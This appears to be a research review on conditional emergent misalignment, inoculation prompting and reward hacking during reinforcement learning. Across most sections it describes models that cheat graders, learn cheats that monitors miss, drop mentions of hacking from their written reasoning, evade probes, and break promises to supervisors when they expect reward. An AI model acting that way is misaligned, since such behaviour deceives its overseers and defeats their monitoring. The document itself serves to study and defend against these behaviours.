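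A second model removed any answer that was itself a recipe, so poisoned dishes did not inflate the scores. GPT-4o also did as well as before on a standard truthfulness test. Misalignment was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on harmful examples can lower the loss by making the model more harmful in general or by making it harmful in contexts like those of the examples. In the recipe data, a model that poisons every dish has a high loss on the safe recipes, so training on them discourages general harmfulness. But no safe recipe contains fish, so training on them does little to discourage a model from being harmful only when a recipe contains fish.

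### Benign data mixed in or added later

Mixing in benign data that look nothing like the harmful data doesn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with that coding prompt.

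| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. With the prompt, diluting the insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment. Some misalignment remained under this cue even at 5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

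Benign training after the harmful training worked much better than mixing the two. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions, in three training runs), but the original GPT-4o gave none, so a trace of the problem probably remained. The later training used fewer than two benign examples for every harmful one, compared with four in the mixture with 20% insecure code. No experiment has compared the two orders with matched data, which would be worth doing.

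### Prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt

After inoculation, the training prompt can become a cue for the trait. In the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching, presenting the standard questions as class material raised misalignment from almost nothing to 7.1%. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test.

Harmless prompts can also work as cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then became misaligned under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially under one that encouraged politically incorrect answers. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did.

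The most extreme case involved a planted persona. The training data contained 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 benign examples. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one from the analysis. The other nine almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Many also gave it under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and under "When roleplaying, be funny!"

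The last of these results is much weaker evidence than the result for the exact inoculation prompt. In models trained without inoculation, the funny prompt also raised the rate to 69%, while the exact inoculation prompt lowered it to zero. The wording of the inoculation prompt also affects which prompts bring the persona back. When that prompt was about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, the persona returned only under the same prompt and close paraphrases.

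In most of these experiments, inoculation helped even with the cue present. In a later run, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code without the teaching explanation gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time on ordinary questions and 64.1% with the classroom cue. With the explanation, the rates were 0.2% and 8.0%. The exception was the Hitler persona, which inoculation made more likely to appear under the cue than it had been by default.

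### Training on a model's own answers

Most of these experiments trained a model on answers written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues therefore asked models to produce bad answers under an inoculation prompt, filtered the results, and fine-tuned each model either on its own answers or on another model's. The table shows misalignment when the training cue was present.

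| Model | Harmful data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

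The benefit was large for two of the models and small for Qwen3-32B. A finer test gave more consistent results. The researchers collected a set of wrong trivia answers from each of five models and ranked the sets by how probable they were for the model being trained. From the most to the fourth most probable set, misalignment under the cue rose from 0.2% to 8.7% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.7% to 15.8% in Qwen3-32B. This is plausibly because an improbable answer leaves more to learn in the weights, even when the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour.

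Training on reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1. A trace might mention that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model a harmless reason for writing one. Under the cue, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on traces and answers together, and 6.3% after training on the same answers alone. The study also compares these figures with the earlier 18.4%, but that run used answers of at most eight words, while this one required at least twenty. Only the fall from 6.3% to 3.1% can therefore be attributed to the reasoning. Qwen3-32B did not benefit, and gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time after training on traces.

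A short extra round of training may do more. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, sampled about 200 answers from inoculated models without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt restored. On dangerous sports advice, this reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 28.9–40.4% to near zero in three models. Training on 200 unrelated instructions helped much less.

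The repair also worked on most of 17 other test prompts, including paraphrases and indirect requests. The main exception was the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, which still produced 11–17% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 60.1% for the original models. The experiments measured only the models' behaviour and did not test how easily they could relearn the trait. They also did not rule out a commenter's concern that the training could teach a model to ignore system prompts in general.

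### Contrast with good data, or the cue alone

One explanation for conditional misalignment is that models learn it from contrast. If fish appear in every example of bad behaviour and in no example of good behaviour, the model can learn when to misbehave. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested whether this contrast is necessary by training three models only on bad medical advice, with no benign data. Every prompt included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags.

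The trained models gave misaligned answers 0.0–1.0% of the time without that instruction and 12.2–22.8% of the time with it. Adding benign medical examples hardly changed either range. A cue can therefore be enough to bring out misaligned answers, at least when it is as conspicuous as this one.

Looser versions of the tag instruction still produced misalignment in 10–11% of answers, about half the rate for the original wording. In another run, every training prompt told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and instructions involving quacking or walking like a duck worked about as well as the original phrase. Misalignment was less confined to the cue for bad financial advice, where up to 16.25% of answers were misaligned without any cue. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are too widespread in general knowledge to isolate.

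However, all three were finished chat models, already trained to answer ordinary requests well without the tags. The experiment therefore removes contrast from the fine-tuning data but not from the models' earlier training.

Adding ordinary data to harmful data can also teach a model a conditional habit that the harmful data alone hardly teach. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data made the copy answer Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

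They explain this with a small regression model. The student can attribute the German to the task, with weight $u$, or to the name, with weight $v$. If the ordinary lists differ from the others only in the name, training minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a+n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise changes to the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so relying on it takes a larger change, and $c$ is much bigger than $a$. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the habit appears with strength

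$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $v$ is about 0.03 with the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and about 0.76 when 100,000 clean lists are added. The clean lists penalize tying the trait to the task, so training ties it to the name instead.

The formula may also explain Saxena's result. An instruction that changes the format of the whole answer is much more prominent than a name, so its penalty could be small. With $c = 10$ and the 1,247 harmful medical examples, $v$ is about 0.83 even without clean data. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured these constants.

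The effect was smaller for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with an inoculation prompt on examples of gaming simple grading criteria. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% when they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. It was 9.7% when the replacements were general instruction data and 6.0% when they were mathematics problems. Each figure is the highest rate during a run, averaged over three runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

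Dymkiewicz and colleagues' finding that clean examples make inoculation safer can be reconciled with this result, because they measured the unwanted trait under other prompts. It became rarer there, but the exact inoculation prompt remained a strong trigger. In both studies, contrast tied the trait more closely to its cue. Some of Dymkiewicz and colleagues' clean examples also came with negations of the inoculation prompt, which taught the models that similar wording was not the cue. To weaken the cue itself, they paired it with some clean answers.

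### When a change of prompt looks like inoculation

If models tie what they learn to the training prompt, any change of prompt after training could make a trait look weaker. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this effect explains part of the measured benefit of inoculation. They repeated seven published experiments with irrelevant training prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most of the experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some trait, occasionally as much as real inoculation did. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a different neutral one lowered emergent misalignment.

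They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model could not rely on exact wording. This usually restored wanted traits that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but the unwanted trait often returned too. Some of the prompts, such as a request for harmful medical advice, described everything the data teach. This left the model with almost nothing to learn, so a low score shows only that training did little.

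The size of the confound varies. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits, and in Grant and colleagues' test, random sentences barely reduced the evil behaviour. Grant and colleagues trained on answers that were themselves evil, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect of training on something narrower, which may make it easier to confine to one prompt. Riché and nielsrolf still think that inoculation accounts for most of the effect when it succeeds. Their experiments used one random seed per condition. Anyone measuring the benefit of an inoculation prompt should include an irrelevant prompt of similar length as a baseline, and test every model under a third prompt that none of them trained on.

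### Deriving test prompts from the training data

Developers who know which examples are harmful can use them to design tests. The experiments above suggest the following procedure:

1. List the features that are more common in the harmful examples than in the rest of the data. Include the topic, the format, the system prompt, any stated purpose, and the length of the answers.
2. Add each feature to ordinary questions that have nothing to do with the harmful task, and keep an unchanged copy of each question. For the recipes, "hey I feel bored" becomes "hey I feel bored on a fishing boat".
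3. After inoculation, also test the exact prompt, paraphrases, negations, and harmless prompts that share its keywords, sentence structure or subject.
4. Put the same questions to the original model and to a model fine-tuned on clean answers with the same cues. If they misbehave too, the cue is provoking bad answers by itself, as the funny prompt did with the Hitler persona.
5. Remove answers that merely repeat the training task, such as recipes or code, and report each question separately. An average can hide one question with a high rate.

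A tester needs to sample many answers to reliably detect a low remaining rate of misalignment. At a rate of 0.41%, the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer is about one in three with 100 answers and about 98% with 1,000.

### When the harmful data are unknown

This procedure requires knowing which examples are harmful. A developer who doesn't know but has the whole training set can still group it by source, subject and format, then test the model with the features of each group. The groups have to include data that looks safe. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers increased misalignment on a matching set of test questions in all four models it studied, with little change elsewhere.

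Training a separate model on each group of data and testing it would also miss some problems. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model trained only on the reward-hacking examples looked almost harmless, and the stronger effect appeared only when those examples were mixed with other data. Testers therefore need to test the model trained on the final mixture. Some cues are easy to overlook because they appear in every example. Riché and nielsrolf note that a model can tie a habit to the hidden markers around a system prompt, so the habit weakens when a tester leaves the system prompt out.

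Someone who has only the finished model has to guess which cues bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing as many kinds of task as possible. They point out that Anthropic's researchers found models that, after reward hacking, behaved well in chats but badly when acting as agents. A broader set of tests can catch a cue as common as agentic work, but it would probably have missed one as rare as a fishing trip.

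## Acting on reward hacking found during reinforcement learning

To test a finished model for conditional misalignment, developers have to guess the cue that triggers it. Bad behavior is easier to find during reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training samples and a monitor can check them as they appear. In the arithmetic game of *Countdown-Code*, for example, a monitor can flag an attempt that passes the test without solving the puzzle. The developer then has to decide how training should treat that attempt. Some of the obvious choices produce a model that cheats only in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

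### Five ways to handle a flagged sample

The choices differ in how they change the update. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Training compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Attempts with a positive advantage $\hat{a}_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A developer with a flagged attempt can:

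- repair the environment, so that the shortcut no longer earns reward
- discard the attempt, so that it has no effect on the update
- penalise it, by lowering its reward
- change the training prompt, so that cheating counts as following instructions
- route its gradient, so that only chosen parameters learn from it.

Repairing the environment is the only one of these options that removes the incentive to cheat, and it doesn't depend on the monitor catching every later attempt. But someone has to understand each shortcut and close it without opening another, possibly across thousands of environments. Even a partial repair seems to help. In one version of the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues told the model in half of the prompts that it could not change the test, and on those prompts they rewarded only the arithmetic. All the training methods they compared then reached roughly the same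 skill at solving puzzles honestly, including methods that had done badly when every prompt allowed cheating. The model could keep learning arithmetic from the repaired prompts even if it always cheated on the others.

### What a penalty rewards

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle four times. It solves the puzzle once, fails once without cheating, and cheats successfully twice, but the monitor flags only one of the cheats. The table shows the advantages if the developer does nothing, subtracts 2 from the flagged attempt's reward, or discards that attempt.

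| Attempt | Reward | No action | Penalty | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | +0.58 | +0.90 | +0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1.73 | −0.30 | −1.41 |
| Flagged cheat | 1 | +0.58 | −1.51 | none |
| Unflagged cheat | 1 | +0.58 | +0.90 | +0.71 |

The penalty discourages the flagged cheat, as intended. But in every column, the unflagged cheat gets as much encouragement as honest success, and the penalty increases that encouragement. Which of the two takes over depends on how often the model succeeds at each. Honest attempts at a hard puzzle often fail, while a cheat that works once will probably work again.

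In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a model with 135 million parameters gets more reward for cheating than for answering honestly. It answers simple questions and receives a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also receives 0.1 for padding the answer with an intensifier such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". The last column adds an invented penalty of 0.5 for flagged answers.

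| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Correctness | Padding | Total | Flagged | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | no | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | yes | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | −0.4 |

Without a penalty, the two padded correct answers tie for the highest reward. Penalising the flagged one makes the unflagged one the highest-scoring answer, and a larger penalty would not change that. In training, the model used both words often without intervention, but settled on "indeed" with the penalty. Across six such environments, both penalising and discarding flagged samples produced models whose cheating was almost all undetectable to the monitor.

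The result was similar in a larger model. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game, starting from a version that cheated on 4.7% of attempts. The game allows several kinds of cheating, and they designed a monitor that caught every case of one kind and none of the others. After training with a penalty, the model cheated on about 26% of attempts but never in the detectable way, so the monitor detected no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

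These experiments show what can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers deliberately chose monitors with simple blind spots and environments in which penalties fail. If a monitor missed cheating at random, the model would have much less to learn, because no particular way of cheating would reliably go undetected.

### Training pressure on the written reasoning

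A model's written reasoning is often the easiest place to spot cheating, but training on that text can make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes evidence of this from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report on the model of that name. The evidence comes from a small, non-production training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

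During the run, the frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61%, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so that pressure is the likely cause.

A rough calculation suggests that the model's vocabulary changed much more than its conduct, so the 61% fall is not good evidence that it cheated less. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. About 46 of those would be silent, up from 11, while the number that the model mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. The calculation is rough because the two measures are not strictly comparable.

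The reasoning of a major commercial model can also omit relevant information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Findings like this make it tempting to use internal measurements as a training signal.

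### Training against probes

A probe could catch misconduct that leaves no trace in the text, but penalising what it detects might teach the model to change its activations while keeping the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes still work after a model is trained against them. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond to toxic internet comments. Their probes used the model's activations at layer 20 to estimate how likely a response was to be toxic.

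They used the probes in two ways. In the first, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and direct preference optimisation taught it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added the probe's output to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

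where $h$ is the average activation and $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ the estimated probability of toxicity.

The table shows the results for preference training. The last column gives the accuracy of new probes fitted after training. Accuracy here is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Source of the preferences | Toxic responses | Accuracy of new probes |
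|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23% | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Toxicity was easier to read from the activations after training against probes than after training against a text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model needs to keep the relevant features to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Another relevant difference is that the probe only chose the response pairs, so no gradient passed through it to push its score down directly.

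In the second method, the gradient does pass through the probe. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, at 0.942–0.958 compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, but new probes reached 0.957–0.973. The penalty also had little effect on toxicity, which rose from 22% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 35% with the penalty, a difference of three responses in a test of 100.

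Each result comes from one training run, and toxicity is unusually convenient to study because a text classifier can label toxic responses, which makes it simple to fit a new probe. Deception is often harder to label, and a developer who could label it reliably would have less need of a probe. Wehner and Fritz also cite studies with less reassuring results. In one, reinforcement learning taught models to evade ordinary linear probes, though some other probe designs were harder to evade. In another, training with a lie detector taught models either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. A developer who trains against a probe should therefore keep other detectors out of training and fit new ones afterwards, using examples that a person has checked.

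### GRAFT: learning from the sample without keeping the lesson

The methods above all use the monitor to decide what the model should do. GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, uses it only to decide which parameters learn from an attempt. The method applies gradient routing to a model that has already finished pretraining:

1. Freeze the model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer. The retain adapter will stay in the final model, and the forget adapter will not.
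2. Let the model attempt the training problems with both adapters on, and leave the rewards unchanged.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, update only the forget adapter and double its gradient. Otherwise, update both.
4. At each step, also train the model with the forget adapter off on an "anchor" environment that doesn't allow cheating. Update only the retain adapter.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

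Apart from a common scaling factor, the gradients for the retain adapter $\theta_R$ and the forget adapter $\theta_F$ are

$$g_R = \nabla_{\theta_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{unflagged}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}\big], \qquad g_F = \nabla_{\theta_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flagged}}\big]$$

Without the doubling, the monitor would in effect penalise the cheats it flags. A flagged attempt updates only half of the new parameters, so the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and training would again favour the cheats that the monitor misses.

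The method also compares rewards with the average for unflagged attempts only. In the four-attempt example, the ordinary average is 0.75, so the three unflagged attempts differ from it by +0.25, −0.75 and +0.25. These differences add up to −0.25, so on balance the retain adapter would learn to make its own attempts less likely. The average of the unflagged attempts alone is 0.67, and the differences from it add up to zero. The anchor environment directly trains the model in the form that the developer plans to deploy, which the ordinary attempts don't do because they all use both adapters.

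The retain adapter still learns from cheats that the monitor misses, so it isn't obvious why GRAFT should work. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A model that already earns full reward with a detectable cheat gains little by discovering others. If the forget adapter makes all cheating more likely, an unflagged cheat is less surprising and changes the retain adapter less, much as inoculation works. The forget adapter may also absorb most of the learning from unflagged cheats. The first reason fits the arithmetic game, where no other kinds of cheating emerged. It can't explain the results in some of the toy environments, where models kept using undetectable cheats throughout training but the deployed versions still cheated little. There is little evidence for the other two reasons.

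### How GRAFT compares with the alternatives

In the arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B with both adapters used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter lowered cheating of every kind to 1.6%, below the 4.7% measured before training. The model then solved more of the puzzles that didn't allow cheating than it had before training, by 16 to 19 percentage points depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The anchor environment, a set of ordinary programming problems, made no significant difference in this game.

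None of the alternatives did as well at both limiting cheating and teaching arithmetic. With no intervention, the model cheated on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models learned less arithmetic. Training only on the anchor environment didn't teach cheating, but it improved arithmetic only slightly. When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and still deleted one at the end, the model did as well at arithmetic but cheated on about 22% of attempts, so most of the benefit comes from the routing.

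Ward and colleagues then gave the trained models two sets of programming problems with editable tests. These rates combine all kinds of cheating.

| Training on the arithmetic game | Cheating, HumanEval | Cheating, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 42.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% |
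| Both adapters, no routing | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT | 1.2% | 9.9% |

The penalised model cheated more than three times as often as the starting model on the LeetCode problems, mostly in a way that was not possible in the arithmetic game. It seems to have learned something more general than one undetected trick. The average for each alternative comes from only three runs, and results vary a lot between runs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

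GRAFT's advantage also depends on the environment. In the version of the game where half of the prompts were safe from cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT at arithmetic and avoiding cheating, and it is much simpler to set up. In one toy environment, the model learned to cheat on every attempt, which left no honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT cannot fix this because it doesn't change the rewards, and a penalty did slightly better. Anchor training also mattered more in the toy environments. Without it, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six.

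The method can also discard useful skills. Unflagged honest attempts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. A developer with several monitors could combine methods, using the most reliable monitor to set penalties and the others to route gradients.

### A larger test on recorded agent work

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models working on multi-turn programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random fifth of these (10% of the data) and treated the rest of the data as unlabelled, so about 44% of the unlabelled records contained reward hacking. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with flawed grading, with and without a prompt that told it to exploit the flaws.

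With that prompt, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the prompt, the results are less clear. Most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

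Oddly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering. A model that had merely failed to learn cheating should behave like the model that never saw any, which cheated on 30% of tasks when told to. The retain adapter has probably learned not to follow the instruction, perhaps because it trained alongside a forget adapter that pushed the other way. That would be closer to suppression than to removal. A developer may not want this either, as Ward and colleagues point out, since the model is ignoring the user's request. A relearning test against the perfectly filtered model would help show whether cheating was suppressed or removed.

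This experiment used one training run per method, and the labelled examples were a random sample of the cheats. A real monitor is more likely to miss the same kinds of cheating every time, as in the arithmetic game. Nobody has tested that case at this scale.

### When cheating leads to wider misalignment

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where models learned it. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Ward and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effects can include deception and the sabotage of research.

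Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that it is uneven. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a replication with openly available models, environments and training software. The models consistently learned to cheat, but only some tests found egregious misalignment. Others found little, and the rates varied. When training included a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged that kind of reasoning. If so, a developer can make reasoning less trustworthy without penalising its content. Removing the KL penalty has its own drawback, because there was more misalignment without it.

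Changing the training prompt may limit the spread of misalignment even when the cheating continues. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, models learned to cheat but scored about the same for misalignment as those that never had. This kind of prompt, called an inoculation prompt, is useful when a developer can't find every flaw in an environment. However, the trained model still cheats, and the prompt may later act as a cue.

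*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether the same reassurance works when it is trained into the model. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted the belief, defended it in debate and under adversarial questions, and judged its own cheating more favourably, but the belief did not protect it against emergent misalignment. A statement in the prompt apparently gives protection that a belief learned from documents does not, perhaps because the statement is present each time the model cheats.

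### Reward-seeking and the variety of environments

A model might behave well in every environment because it has learned to work out what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically, so they devised a way to separate the two:

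1. Write about 4,600 synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour, and a similar number in which another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on both sets.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If $R_1$ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers the behaviour, and $R_2$ the rate in the other copy, the gap is

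$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the correct authority in most tests.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences swapped, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap $\Delta$ grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, showed the same pattern.

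Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, the late checkpoint also followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. Responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less between checkpoints, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. Training models to cheat had a similar effect. In one style test, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

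Penalties are even riskier when a model is reward-seeking, because it might learn what that grader penalizes and behave as before where it expects no grader. Repairing environments is also limited as a remedy. The standard way to train out a bad rule is to add situations where it fails, but the rule "do what earns reward" never fails in training.

More varied training environments could even make the problem worse. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, a trick specific to one of them is reinforced by about 1,000 updates, and with 1,000 environments, by about 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced by up to 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science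 of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL*.

The evidence from real models is still mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3's training. Reducing the variety of training environments would be a poor response in any case, since a model trained on only a few is more likely to learn tricks specific to them. A developer can instead run the contrastive test on several checkpoints from the same run.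 If the gap grows during training, good behaviour under the grader becomes weaker evidence of how the model will behave without one.

<!-- Editor: The Obfuscation Atlas is left out because your check on whether the "not to be used" refusal also covers its abstract is still open. MacDiarmid et al.'s figures and three mitigations are also missing: their paper was refused and no other page here gives them. -->
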